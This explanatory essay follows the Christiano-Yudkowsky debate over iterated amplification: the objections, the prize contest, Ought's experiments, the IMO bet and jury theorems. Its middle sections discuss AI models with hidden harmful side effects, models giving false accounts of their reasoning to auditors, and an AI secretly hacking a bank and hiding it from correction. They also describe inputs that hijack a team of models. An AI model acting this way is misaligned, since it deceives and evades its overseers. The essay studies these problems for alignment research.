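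Christiano replied that he hoped to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He said his argument had never been that aligned parts make an aligned whole, and agreed that a team of aligned agents could end up running something unaligned, in which case amplification would have failed. He thought their remaining disagreement was about how far people can break difficult thinking into pieces, and he hoped to settle it by experiment. He wouldn't use Yudkowsky's own example, because machine learning in 2018 was nowhere near inventing new algorithms. He expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him, but wasn't sure which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder.

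They also drew different lessons from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Christiano had offered it as a model of amplification. The program searches ahead for good moves, a neural network learns to predict the results of the search, and the next search starts from the improved network. Yudkowsky answered that this process does not drift away from good play because the rules of Go define winning exactly. He described a different network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. If developers train it to predict its own later states, with no outside score, it can only reach the moves it would have settled on anyway. In his view, amplification would have the same limit, so it could work only if the people or models at the start would become very wise given unlimited time.

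Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't think this was a strong objection. He believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky wasn't very worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as he understood the plan, each member might be less intelligent than the average person and would work for only a day, because longer runs would produce too few training examples. He wasn't sure that a society of people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

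Zhu argues for the other side. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower would need 100 years to match one year of that person's progress, and that each further drop of 20 points slows progress by the same factor. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The factor of 100 is a guess, and the argument fails if at some level extra time stops helping at all. Christiano accepts that there is such a level. He thinks that chimpanzees fall below it and that most humans past some threshold of intelligence are above it. Zhu's example also involves one person who keeps their memories for two billion years, while a team of one-day workers has to write everything down for the next shift.

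One reader of the critique found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each could replace one scientist working for a year, but doubted that a trillion scientists could do it in ten minutes each. Someone with a week can absorb what earlier workers found and add to it, but in ten minutes they could only handle fragments, like the person in Searle's room. Someone replied that the knowledge could be distributed, with each worker responsible for one part of a theory. Put this way, much of the first objection depends on facts about human work that researchers could measure.

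### Hidden extras

Yudkowsky's second objection, which he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem, is that a supervisor can easily test whether a model does X, but not whether it does only X. Suppose a model writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run the program, count its moves and reward the model. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals, and a test of its cube-solving would never reveal this. There are countless possible extras, and nobody can write a simple score that penalises them all. A careful team therefore has new basic problems to solve, while a careless team can train on the easy test and push ahead. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that difficulties of this general sort would add up to two extra years of development.

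Christiano accepted the problem and proposed two steps. The first, which he calls informed oversight, gives a smarter overseer some view into the weaker model's thinking, so that the overseer can tell when the model has chosen an action for its bad side effect. In the second, developers look for the situations in which a model is most likely to behave terribly, or for proof that it won't. He said that both steps were hard and that his approach also depended on amplification working, but he saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either step was impossible.

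The random inspections also depend on the first of these steps. Suppose a model gains 1 point by cheating undetected and the team inspects 1 percent of its work. If every inspection detects cheating, any penalty above 99 points makes cheating lose points on average. If inspections detect it half the time, the penalty must be above 199 points. If they never detect it, no penalty is large enough, and X-and-only-X is a reason to fear that inspections would never detect some kinds of cheating. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees that a model's explanations will match its actual reasoning. He expects honesty to be the easiest way for the model to earn a high reward, because a false account tends to contain inconsistencies that a thorough auditor can find. He also describes producing understandable explanations of a model's thinking as a major open problem, and the one Christiano was then concentrating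 on.

### Copying people

Yudkowsky saw one way around X-and-only-X, and he found it the most interesting idea in Christiano's work. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. His third objection was that developers couldn't get an exact imitation safely.

Yudkowsky argued that it is usually harder to imitate something exactly than to outperform it. Building a program to beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a human exactly would need every human ability as well as its own, so he thought it would have to be a superintelligence. Dangerous AI might then arrive well before AI that could imitate humans exactly. Developers would also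 need an enormously powerful system that they had no reason to trust before they could begin making trustworthy ones.

Developers could settle for a rougher copy of a person, but Yudkowsky thought its safety would depend on how it differed from the original. A copy that behaved just like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, and differed in no other way, would probably be fine. A copy that merely fooled human examiners would come with no guarantee of safety, because it could do any harmful thing the examiners wouldn't notice. He worried that if developers lowered their standards enough for a safe AI to do the copying, the result would no longer be very intelligent, or human, or known to be aligned.

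Christiano agreed with most of this but said it wasn't his plan. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and he was relying on informed oversight and the search for worst cases to deal with hidden extras. If those worked, the imitations could be poor without being dangerous, though amplification would then have to make up for their lack of ability. The third objection therefore removes a possible safeguard but doesn't refute his version of the plan. The plan then depends entirely on the overseer, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI capable of imitating even rather slow-witted people in such detail would be clever enough to hide things from it.

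### A million predictors

Yudkowsky's fourth objection concerned an idea Christiano had mentioned in an earlier conversation for getting honest imitations from untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one had the simple goal of predicting faithfully. Whenever the predictions differed enough, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that had predicted badly.

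Running a million predictors instead of one takes about a million times as much computation. Yudkowsky also estimated how much human help the tests would need. He imagined a team that exchanges a quadrillion messages, of which an attacker needs to corrupt only one of a particular billion. A dishonest predictor can leave itself that chance by taking one millionth of the probability away from the honest messages. It then does worse than an honest predictor by only about one part in a million on each test. After a million tests, the odds against it have shifted by a factor of about 2.7, and reaching roughly 1,000 to 1 takes seven million. He doubled that to 14 million because some of a million dishonest predictors would get lucky. Each test needs a person to think for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of human thought. He suspected that every bad predictor might require another 14 million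 tests.

Christiano wasn't sure of these figures, and added a note that after five more minutes he might have seen a way to use fewer samples. His best guess was that a small fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. He called this a tricky mathematical problem, but not a frightening one compared with the rest. He had listed the idea as one of three possible approaches when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, but had since largely given up on it and become more hopeful about methods for verifying models and seeing inside them.

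Christiano was stricter than Yudkowsky about how much slower an aligned system could be than its unaligned rivals. Yudkowsky could accept one that ran about 20 times slower. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was hopeless and thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed".

### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky ended with the claims that together made up something like his crux, meaning that he would change his conclusion if he changed his mind about them. He wrote D for whatever degree of imperfection the plan allows in an imitation. He would begin to take a practical interest in the plan if he believed all of the following:

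- Before unaligned AI ends the world, developers can get AIs powerful enough to learn D-imperfect imitations of people, and similar imitations of whole teams of those imitations.
- Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy.
- Together the imitations are capable enough to carry out a pivotal act, a single achievement large enough to change the world's situation, and the goodness of the members governs what the team does. Imitations of the team keep this property.
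- Developers can either trust one very powerful AI to do the imitating, or extract honest imitations from a group of AIs that they mostly don't trust.

Yudkowsky added requirements to the last condition. If developers could trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully, they should explain why they couldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they used a group of untrusted AIs, they must be able to test it against real people, and he doubted that they could find even 100 who were trustworthy enough. If the scheme needed millions, they would also have to give a believable account of the government that would run it. He asked Christiano to address the technical conditions first, to keep the argument from becoming political. Christiano thought that the disagreement was almost entirely technical, and that needing a million people wouldn't rule the plan out.

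A list like this gives a panel of judges specific claims to discuss. It also shows how moderate differences over each condition can produce a large difference over the whole plan. Suppose, for illustration, that the four conditions are independent. A judge who is 90 percent confident of each would give the whole list a 66 percent chance, and one who is 70 percent confident of each would give it 24 percent. They would vote in opposite ways on whether the plan is likely to work, although both think every condition is probably true.

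### Whether deference is easy to learn

Much of the argument that followed the FAQ was about corrigibility. Zhu had asked what would keep a model's idea of human wishes from being distorted as each round of assistants supervised the next. Christiano answered that the rounds need to pass on a cautious disposition to check with the overseers, rather than a precise picture of what people want. His intuition was that corrigibility has a simple core which people could teach to a powerful AI, and that a somewhat corrigible agent would want to become more so, because anyone careful about making mistakes also wants to get better at noticing them. If he is right, small errors in the disposition would tend to shrink over the rounds. Zhu reported that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the plan if corrigibility turned out to be unsafe to learn or not robust.

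Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but thought developers would be very unlikely to find it by training on human-labelled examples. He thought deference goes against the way capable minds naturally work, and compared building a deferential AI to building a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is a prime number. Such a mind could probably exist, and its description might be fairly short. But 51 is 3 × 17, and nearly everything else the system learned would push it towards noticing that. It would have to keep the false belief while improving the rest of its thinking, and examples of what people imagine they would say if 51 were prime wouldn't teach it how. He expected deference to break down under the same kind of pressure, partly because of the problem of fully updated deference, which was his objection to Russell's off-switch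 argument.

The comparison with 51 doesn't settle much. A clever system will keep running into evidence against a false belief about arithmetic, but learning more about the world needn't undermine a wish to help someone, because a wish is neither true nor false. Yudkowsky would answer that almost any detailed way of thinking eventually produces reasons not to defer, whatever wish it began with. Neither he nor Christiano had an experiment or a proof that bore directly on this general claim about minds.

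Yudkowsky also doubted the training method. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, makes many small adjustments to reduce a model's errors on its training examples. Yudkowsky expected models trained this way to do mostly what developers want but to keep "weird squiggles", his term for strange exceptions on inputs that look ordinary. He argued that a powerful system would eventually encounter these exceptions because it searches through unusual plans. Christiano replied that developers would keep training on whatever unusual situations the system produced. He wanted a model that never did anything irreversible, with a wide safety margin around such actions, and hoped that this would be much easier to learn than the precise boundaries of what people want.

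Another participant questioned whether developers could treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, smaller task. If an AI helps with something as large as preventing a nuclear war, one mistaken view of the world could spoil many of its small decisions at once.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were sometimes answering different questions. Christiano cared about whether people could combine agents without introducing new incorrigible behaviour, and about how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input. He thought Yudkowsky was mostly asking whether a model that learned corrigibility in one situation would keep it in a new one. Christiano said he didn't care about that question because he hadn't seriously considered relying on such generalization in more than four years.

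Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about the value of repeating the rounds. Yudkowsky wrote that if developers could inspect each small step of thought for properties that add up to an intelligent and corrigible whole, they would already know how to build an aligned AI directly. Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe, though very expensive, AI without the repeated rounds, and said this was a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. He said he would be quite happy if that were the whole disagreement, but he guessed it was about half. He thought the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could guarantee how a model behaves in the worst case.

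### The two probability estimates

As Yudkowsky understood it, the plan required complicated, untested ideas to work after only about six months of debugging. He wrote that if this were possible, generative adversarial networks (GANs) would have worked the first time anyone tried them and become stable within six months. A GAN pairs a network that produces fake data with one that tries to detect it, and researchers had found GANs hard to train. Christiano answered that they pretty much did work the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says he had them running on the night he thought of them. Christiano agreed that they were unstable but thought anyone could have predicted this on paper, and he was comfortable with a lot of tinkering if aligning AI turned out to be similar.

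He also rejected the idea that everything had to work on the first try, arguing that developers could run many experiments on smaller systems, where failures would do no lasting harm. He cared about how the work grew as AI improved, and compared it to the work of writing a cryptography library. Getting the library to work takes time, and so do the first few attempts to use it with longer keys. After that, programmers can keep up with faster computers with little extra work by choosing a longer key. He said Yudkowsky's position was like insisting that stronger eavesdroppers always mean a lot more work.

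Christiano then put numbers on the disagreement. He was arguing for a chance of more than 1/3 that alignment is the kind of task that scales well in this sense, and he understood Yudkowsky to be arguing for a chance of more than 90 percent that it isn't. Both figures are about alignment work in general, not the chance that iterated amplification succeeds.

The two estimates of the probability that alignment scales well, 10 percent and 1/3, are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. They correspond to odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 2, so evidence 4.5 times as likely if alignment scales well as if it doesn't would move someone from the first estimate to the second. Both estimates are also below 50 percent. If a panel had asked the two men only whether alignment was more likely than not to scale well, both could have answered no, and the panel would have missed their disagreement.

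Christiano added that even this wasn't the crux of their largest disagreements. He already thought it quite possible that alignment would need a lot of ongoing, improvised work. Even if Yudkowsky made him certain that it would, he would still be far from agreeing with MIRI's public position on how to respond.

### What kept them apart

At the start of his critique, Yudkowsky warned that he couldn't pass Paul Christiano's ideological Turing test (ITT), meaning he couldn't state Christiano's view well enough for it to pass as Christiano's own account. He said he might be criticising his own misunderstanding. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had fairly described the problems but not Christiano's current beliefs. Christiano also didn't know how hard Yudkowsky expected the problems to be. His impression was "just about as hard as solving alignment from scratch", but he had no clear sense of why.

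The plan also kept changing. Yudkowsky complained that when he raised an objection, Christiano's answer would deal with part of it but make some other difficulty worse. He could see no single version of the plan in which all the answers held at once. For example, if exact imitation took too many resources, Christiano could allow inexact imitation, but then it mattered how quickly the safety guarantee weakened. The million predictors were under active consideration when the two men discussed them, but Christiano had mostly dropped them by the time Yudkowsky's objection appeared.

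A judge has to know which version of a plan to assess, even though a researcher is entitled to improve the plan when someone finds a fault in it. Christiano hadn't written down a full version. Even Zhu, who had checked his understanding with Christiano many times, said in the FAQ that he was still confused about what one central idea implied for the models' abilities. A reader of the discussion thought that most of the progress had come from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations of his plan. This was slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones, and the reader asked why the two didn't sit down together for a weekend. Somebody else preferred a public argument because others could learn from it.

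Christiano and Yudkowsky also compared the plan with different alternatives. MIRI was then working on what it calls agent foundations, mathematical research into how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and handle uncertainty. Christiano thought that most of the core difficulties in his plan would also affect this kind of research, and that the people doing it were putting them off. He could see agent foundations solving them only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview summary published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he says he cares more about aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, whereas MIRI is more willing to settle for a system with very narrow abilities. A fault shared by every competitive plan therefore gives Christiano no reason to abandon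 his, but it might give MIRI a reason to aim for something narrower.

Christiano opened his replies by calling Yudkowsky's points "legitimate difficulties faced by my proposal", and he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. Both agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, that nobody should rely on perfect imitation, and that the plan was unfinished. They disagreed about what it would take to finish it. Yudkowsky thought his objections together meant that the plan couldn't produce an aligned AI unless developers already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano felt that he was making steady progress.

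In 2018, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether iterated amplification would work, but judges who asked them whether it was progress could have had a yes from both. Yudkowsky judged the plan by a standard that he thought his own institute, MIRI, hadn't met either. He couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would work to align an AGI, and he thought it odd that people expected to have a nearly workable scheme already. He considered an idea that squarely addressed even one difficulty a large and unusual accomplishment, and he thought the insight about trustworthy imitation might prove vital one day. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished Christiano could use more.

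## Attempts to settle that dispute with experiments, paid criticism and bets

In March 2018, the same month Yudkowsky wrote his critique, Christiano offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. People had until 20 April to submit any argument, paper or code, including work they had already published. Christiano would pick his favourite one to three entries, perhaps with other people's help, and made "no promise that my decisions will be defensible".

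Four years later, Riggs hoped to use an unclaimed prize as evidence that alignment is hard. Christiano ruled out the similar inference that his own plan was promising because nobody could prove it doomed. He hadn't explained his ideas clearly, so entrants might struggle to say what was wrong with them even if the ideas were completely wrong. He only wanted to understand the difficulties slightly better.

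He already knew of many possible problems and listed several that might make the plan fail. Some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to split into smaller tasks. Amplification might magnify certain errors uncontrollably. Corrigibility might be an incoherent idea, or too hard to learn, or might not survive amplification. Naming one of these problems again wouldn't help him much, so he most wanted entries that went through the plausible responses to a problem and showed that they all failed.

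This is much harder than finding a fault, because the critic has to argue that no fix exists. A reader asked how anyone could show this, and whether a mathematical proof would do. Christiano said that a proof probably wouldn't convince him by itself, because there are too many ways to turn the informal problem into a formal one. He would accept informal reasons to think that nobody would find a fix. He gave the example of an argument against a proposed fix to an idealised method of prediction. The fix depended on a weight, and the argument showed that the fix would fail completely if the weight was slightly wrong. That left Christiano very sceptical about any fix of the same type.

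### The winning objections

Christiano gave the largest award, $5,000, to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the discussion around it. The post concerns a safeguard called security amplification. A long or unusual message might manipulate its reader, so Christiano wanted each person in the team to see only a small piece of any question.

Wei Dai objected that people have knowledge they can use only when they see the whole task. A translator reading a full sentence draws on years of experience that they couldn't write down as rules. Most of that experience is useless when several translators each see only a fragment of the sentence. Dai thought the same was probably true of corrigibility. To help a user while leaving them in control, a person forms a picture of the user, works out what the request means and weighs it against the user's values. People can't explain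 how they do much of this. A team whose members each saw only a fragment would tend to take requests too literally and might miss ambiguities.

Christiano had accepted that the system would lose some abilities when tasks were split. He hoped an amplified system could regain them later from outside sources, by using texts and recordings or asking people questions. Wei Dai argued that the same difficulty would return. If the system asked an outside person large questions, it might corrupt that person and then learn from the person it had corrupted. If it asked only small questions, it wouldn't get all the information it needed. He also couldn't see what the team contributed if its members could do only literal-minded work, since developers could train a model directly on the outside sources.

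Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to the same safeguard. He argued that any team useful enough to answer general questions would probably be Turing complete, meaning that the right input could make it run any computer program. The team might then produce whatever an attacker wanted, even if no individual had read anything manipulative. Langlois pointed out that systems often have this property by accident. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker who can't add code to a computer runs pieces of its existing code in a new order. William Saunders added that small messages might make such attacks harder to stop, because nobody in the team would see enough of a malicious input to recognise it.

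Christiano paid the remaining $2,000 to a user called William_S for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the plan. He considered this a clarification rather than a new observation.

One commenter raised a danger that a panel judging only the technical argument would miss. Iterated amplification might look safe enough to use even if researchers never solved its subtler problems, and policymakers worried about war or economic competition might go ahead with it. The world could then be worse off than if people could build only AI that was obviously dangerous.

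### The plan's author as judge

Wei Dai's and Langlois's objections both developed problems from Christiano's own list. Christiano said the contest had helped clarify his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain his research better, but he didn't say he had given up any part of the plan. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, which won the top award, he called the objection "reasonable but not decisive".

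Wei Dai and Christiano also meant different things by "corrigibility". Suppose someone asks an AI to make money and it secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. In his argument, Wei Dai treated mistakes like this as failures of corrigibility. Christiano regarded them as a lack of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it had hidden the hacking because it knew the user would correct it. Wei Dai later added a note to his post saying he had used the word differently. Christiano thought the post was a fair response to what he had published, but said his thinking had become much sharper since then, though he still had no simple definition.

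An independent judge would have had to decide whether the objection should count against the published plan or the one Christiano now had in mind. Christiano could reward it for exposing a weakness in the published plan and still keep his current one. A researcher who judges criticism of his own plan can learn from it cheaply and quickly, and only Christiano knew his plan well enough to say which criticisms were new to him. But this gives outsiders little reason to change their minds, because the researcher decides whether an objection is fatal and has the most to lose if it is.

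Wei Dai then asked whether anything short of building such an AI could resolve their disagreement. He thought clear results would take a lot of amplification, probably more than experiments with people could provide. Christiano hoped to see a clearer concept of corrigibility before powerful AI arrived. He also hoped for experiments that showed how people split up complex tasks and where this might introduce harmful optimisation. If his approach succeeded, he expected that any significant uncertainties could be resolved before then. But he saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the "pure" version of the plan. That would leave a messier version, and it would be hard to tell in advance whether its problems were serious.

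### Splitting up an argument

In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano had suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and trying them. Ought, a research organisation funded by donations, was already studying the idea they disagreed about, which it called factored cognition. It wanted to know when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small part of the problem.

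Ought used people in place of models. By October 2019 it had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. It had also switched from asking groups to solve a problem piece by piece to asking them to evaluate an expert's work in the same way. The new task corresponds to the part of iterated amplification in which the team rewards a new model for good work instead of giving it examples to copy.

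*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes one of these experiments. The researchers created short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. With no argument beneath the claim, participants told true claims from false ones no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument, the method beat chance across a range of settings, because people could pick out implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

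The participants also disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The chance of an error grows with each step. In a hypothetical case where people wrongly reject 10 percent of valid steps and their errors are independent, they would accept all five steps of a sound argument only 59 percent of the time. If they wrongly reject 20 percent, that falls to 33 percent. Iterated amplification would need far larger trees of questions, so it would also need a way to correct such errors.

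These results don't support either man's position. Yudkowsky doubted that a team could invent an advanced piece of mathematics that none of its members understood, and checking a short argument about a film review doesn't require that. He could therefore have accepted a complete success without changing his mind, and Christiano could have attributed a complete failure to small trees, unclear guidelines or too few people. To settle anything between them, an experiment would have to use a task on which they had committed to different predictions.

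Ought thought that larger trees, more varied evidence and different guidelines would improve the results. But the later posts on Ought's list are about forecasting and then Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to find and summarise academic papers. Ought presented Elicit as another way to pursue the idea, with models doing small tasks that people could understand. It argued that building powerful AI this way might be safer than training a model only on final results, if the approach worked as well at larger scales. The film-review experiments therefore had not confirmed the idea, but they had not given Ought a reason to drop it either.

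Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, named Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI as others interested in the original question. He also mentioned Selection-Inference, a method in which a language model reasons in steps that each make sense on their own. Such work can show whether models reason well in small steps. Christiano's argument also depends on each model staying aligned while it learns from a team of its predecessors, which a single round of good reasoning can't establish.

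### The 2021 conversations

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed an essay in which Christiano had argued that people disagree mainly about what happens before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in ability, while Christiano expected AI to improve more smoothly and have large effects on the economy along the way.

In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to apply these views to a new result. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano disagreed. He said they could keep trying to work out what his view was, but it was slow going and he was inclined to give up. Yudkowsky didn't want all the blame for the misunderstanding, and complained that Christiano spent too little time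 explaining how his view fitted particular real events.

They did agree to measure the jump by how many frames earlier systems would have needed to reach the same score. One outside estimate was about four times as many. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold improvement wasn't very surprising. Few people had been working on the problem, and the leading system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hadn't held the record when it came out. He said he would be more surprised if DeepMind had made a serious effort at the same task and failed.

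Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on transformative AI coming from a mainstream line of research instead of a neglected one. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He said a large, valuable application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field few people were working on.

That gave them a crux that later events could test, but it was about the economics of AI research. Gradual progress would give developers more time to correct failures, but a steady rise in Atari scores is no evidence of whether a team of aligned models is itself aligned.

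### Christiano's list

Christiano gave a fuller account of their differences in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly in response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, with the disagreements "mostly stated without argument". He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that many alignment projects don't make progress on the key difficulties. He also agreed that people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the biggest questions, because companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment.

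The list clarified their 2018 argument about succeeding on the first try. Christiano now accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a failure would be irreversible, but he argued that they could still learn from earlier experiments and failures. Two judges could therefore agree about the critical try and still disagree about how much developers would learn from experiments before it.

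He also thought AI systems would greatly speed up alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous, and that people could check the work because checking is much easier than inventing in almost every technical field. He didn't consider MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility much evidence that the idea was unworkable. He thought society had put so little effort into alignment that nobody yet knew how hard it was.

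Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often objected to one particular way of carrying out a research project, when future researchers could choose another. To show that the project would fail, Christiano argued, Yudkowsky would have to consider its strongest versions and ask whether people could overcome his objections as they learned more. Christiano had asked something similar of entrants in 2018. He also didn't think Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for people who disagreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2018 that he couldn't pass one for Christiano.

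Much of the dispute rested on intuitions, and Christiano proposed two ways to test them. If Yudkowsky had learned his intuitions from experience, they should help him make better predictions than people who lacked them. If they came from reasoning, he should be able to write the arguments down. Christiano compared this to two mathematicians whose instincts about a theorem differ. Each may have good instincts from years of proving similar theorems, but they settle the disagreement with a proof.

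One reader had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky before Christiano published his, and the two lists had many points in common. Yudkowsky asked why the reader had kept it private, and suspected that people were afraid to disagree openly until Christiano did. If he was right, published opinions in the field did not accurately reflect what qualified people thought.

### The Olympiad bet

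Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction on which they clearly differed. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end. They settled on a smaller question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025.

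Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility rather than money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) and later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 percent. He separately gave a 4 percent probability to an AI solving a contest's hardest problem, with a rule for deciding which problem counted as hardest.

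In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof independently and finalized the scores once all three agreed. Commenters on the bet at first disagreed about whether the result met its terms. A prediction market on the question then resolved to yes, and one commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

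The result should make an observer trust Yudkowsky's view more, because he had given it twice the probability. If the observer started out trusting the two equally, the weight on Yudkowsky's view rises to

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08) = 67 percent,

and Christiano's falls to 33. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's weight would have risen to

0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.84) = 52 percent,

because both men had expected that outcome. Christiano expressed the same asymmetry in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

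Even the larger shift is probably too big. One reader suggested changing the odds by a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2, which would move the observer only from 50 to 51 percent. Christiano largely agreed that a big update would be unreasonable, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He also wrote that they should make more bets.

He had said beforehand that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a sudden leap in what AI can do) from 30 to 50 percent. He would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. By his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which neither system solved. He also said that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and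 Yudkowsky were probably optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives further reason for a small update. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Google had already reported in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 in a similar American contest. The Olympiad had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could hardly show whether AI had gained any new ability. Epoch AI still thought the models had become more reliable, because each had only one chance to submit and made no logical errors in five proofs.

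The result provides almost no evidence about whether iterated amplification would work. It would support the plan only if an AI were more likely to win gold if the plan works than if it doesn't, and neither man gave a reason to think so. Faster progress would leave less time to develop any alignment method, not just Christiano's. A judge could use the bet to decide how far to trust each man's forecasts about AI, but would still have to assess Yudkowsky's objections to the plan separately.

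### Where the two men stood on the plan

By 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about the ideas behind iterated amplification. Christiano wrote in his list that Yudkowsky was fairly confident that developers couldn't train powerful systems to imitate human thinking, because too much of that thinking is hidden. Christiano found this plausible but not obvious. He thought the chance that such training could be economically competitive had risen to roughly 50 percent because of five years of progress in language models. He added that many methods lie between copying individual steps of reasoning and training only on results.

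Christiano still favoured the principle behind the plan. He was most optimistic about approaches that use reinforcement learning only when the source of the reward becomes more intelligent along with the system being trained, as in iterated amplification. But he wrote that no current plan for aligning AI was very likely to work without a lot of trial and modification.

In 2018, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that amplification could do no better than a person with unlimited time to think, but Christiano didn't consider this a strong objection. In 2022, he included a similar limit in a list of difficulties from his group's work on eliciting latent knowledge. He wrote that most known ways of training an AI to answer questions people can't answer seem to work only for questions those people could answer with far more computing power, and that this "does not always seem good enough".

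## How reliable a panel's vote is

Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't settle their dispute over iterated amplification by arguing, paying critics or betting. A funder who still needed an answer could ask a panel to vote, as one commenter on Riggs's post suggested in 2022. The vote's reliability depends on how often each judge is right and whether the judges make the same mistakes. Mathematicians have worked out how these factors combine, and researchers have tested panels on conference papers, forecasts and factual questions.

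### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it in modern terms. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2. The judges are also independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group with an odd number of judges is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

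If p is 0.6, for example, a majority vote of three judges is right 65 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for five judges and about 98 percent for 101. When judges are usually wrong, a larger panel is less reliable. If p is 0.4, a majority vote of 101 judges is right only about 2 percent of the time.

Nobody knows what p is for judges of alignment proposals, because no judge has a track record on plans for systems that don't exist yet. A weather forecaster builds up a record that others can check, since each forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a plan would work has such an answer, even if nobody can look it up, but whether an entry is progress may not, because that partly depends on what the judges value.

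Independence is hard to achieve too. A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and experiment on the same few families of models. If those models are a poor guide to more capable ones, they will mislead many judges at once.

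Judges' mistakes may well be independent once the shared evidence is held fixed, so one way to keep the theorem is to apply it separately to each possible state of the evidence. But in some of those states the evidence is misleading and most judges will be wrong, which breaks the assumption that p is above 1/2. The Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

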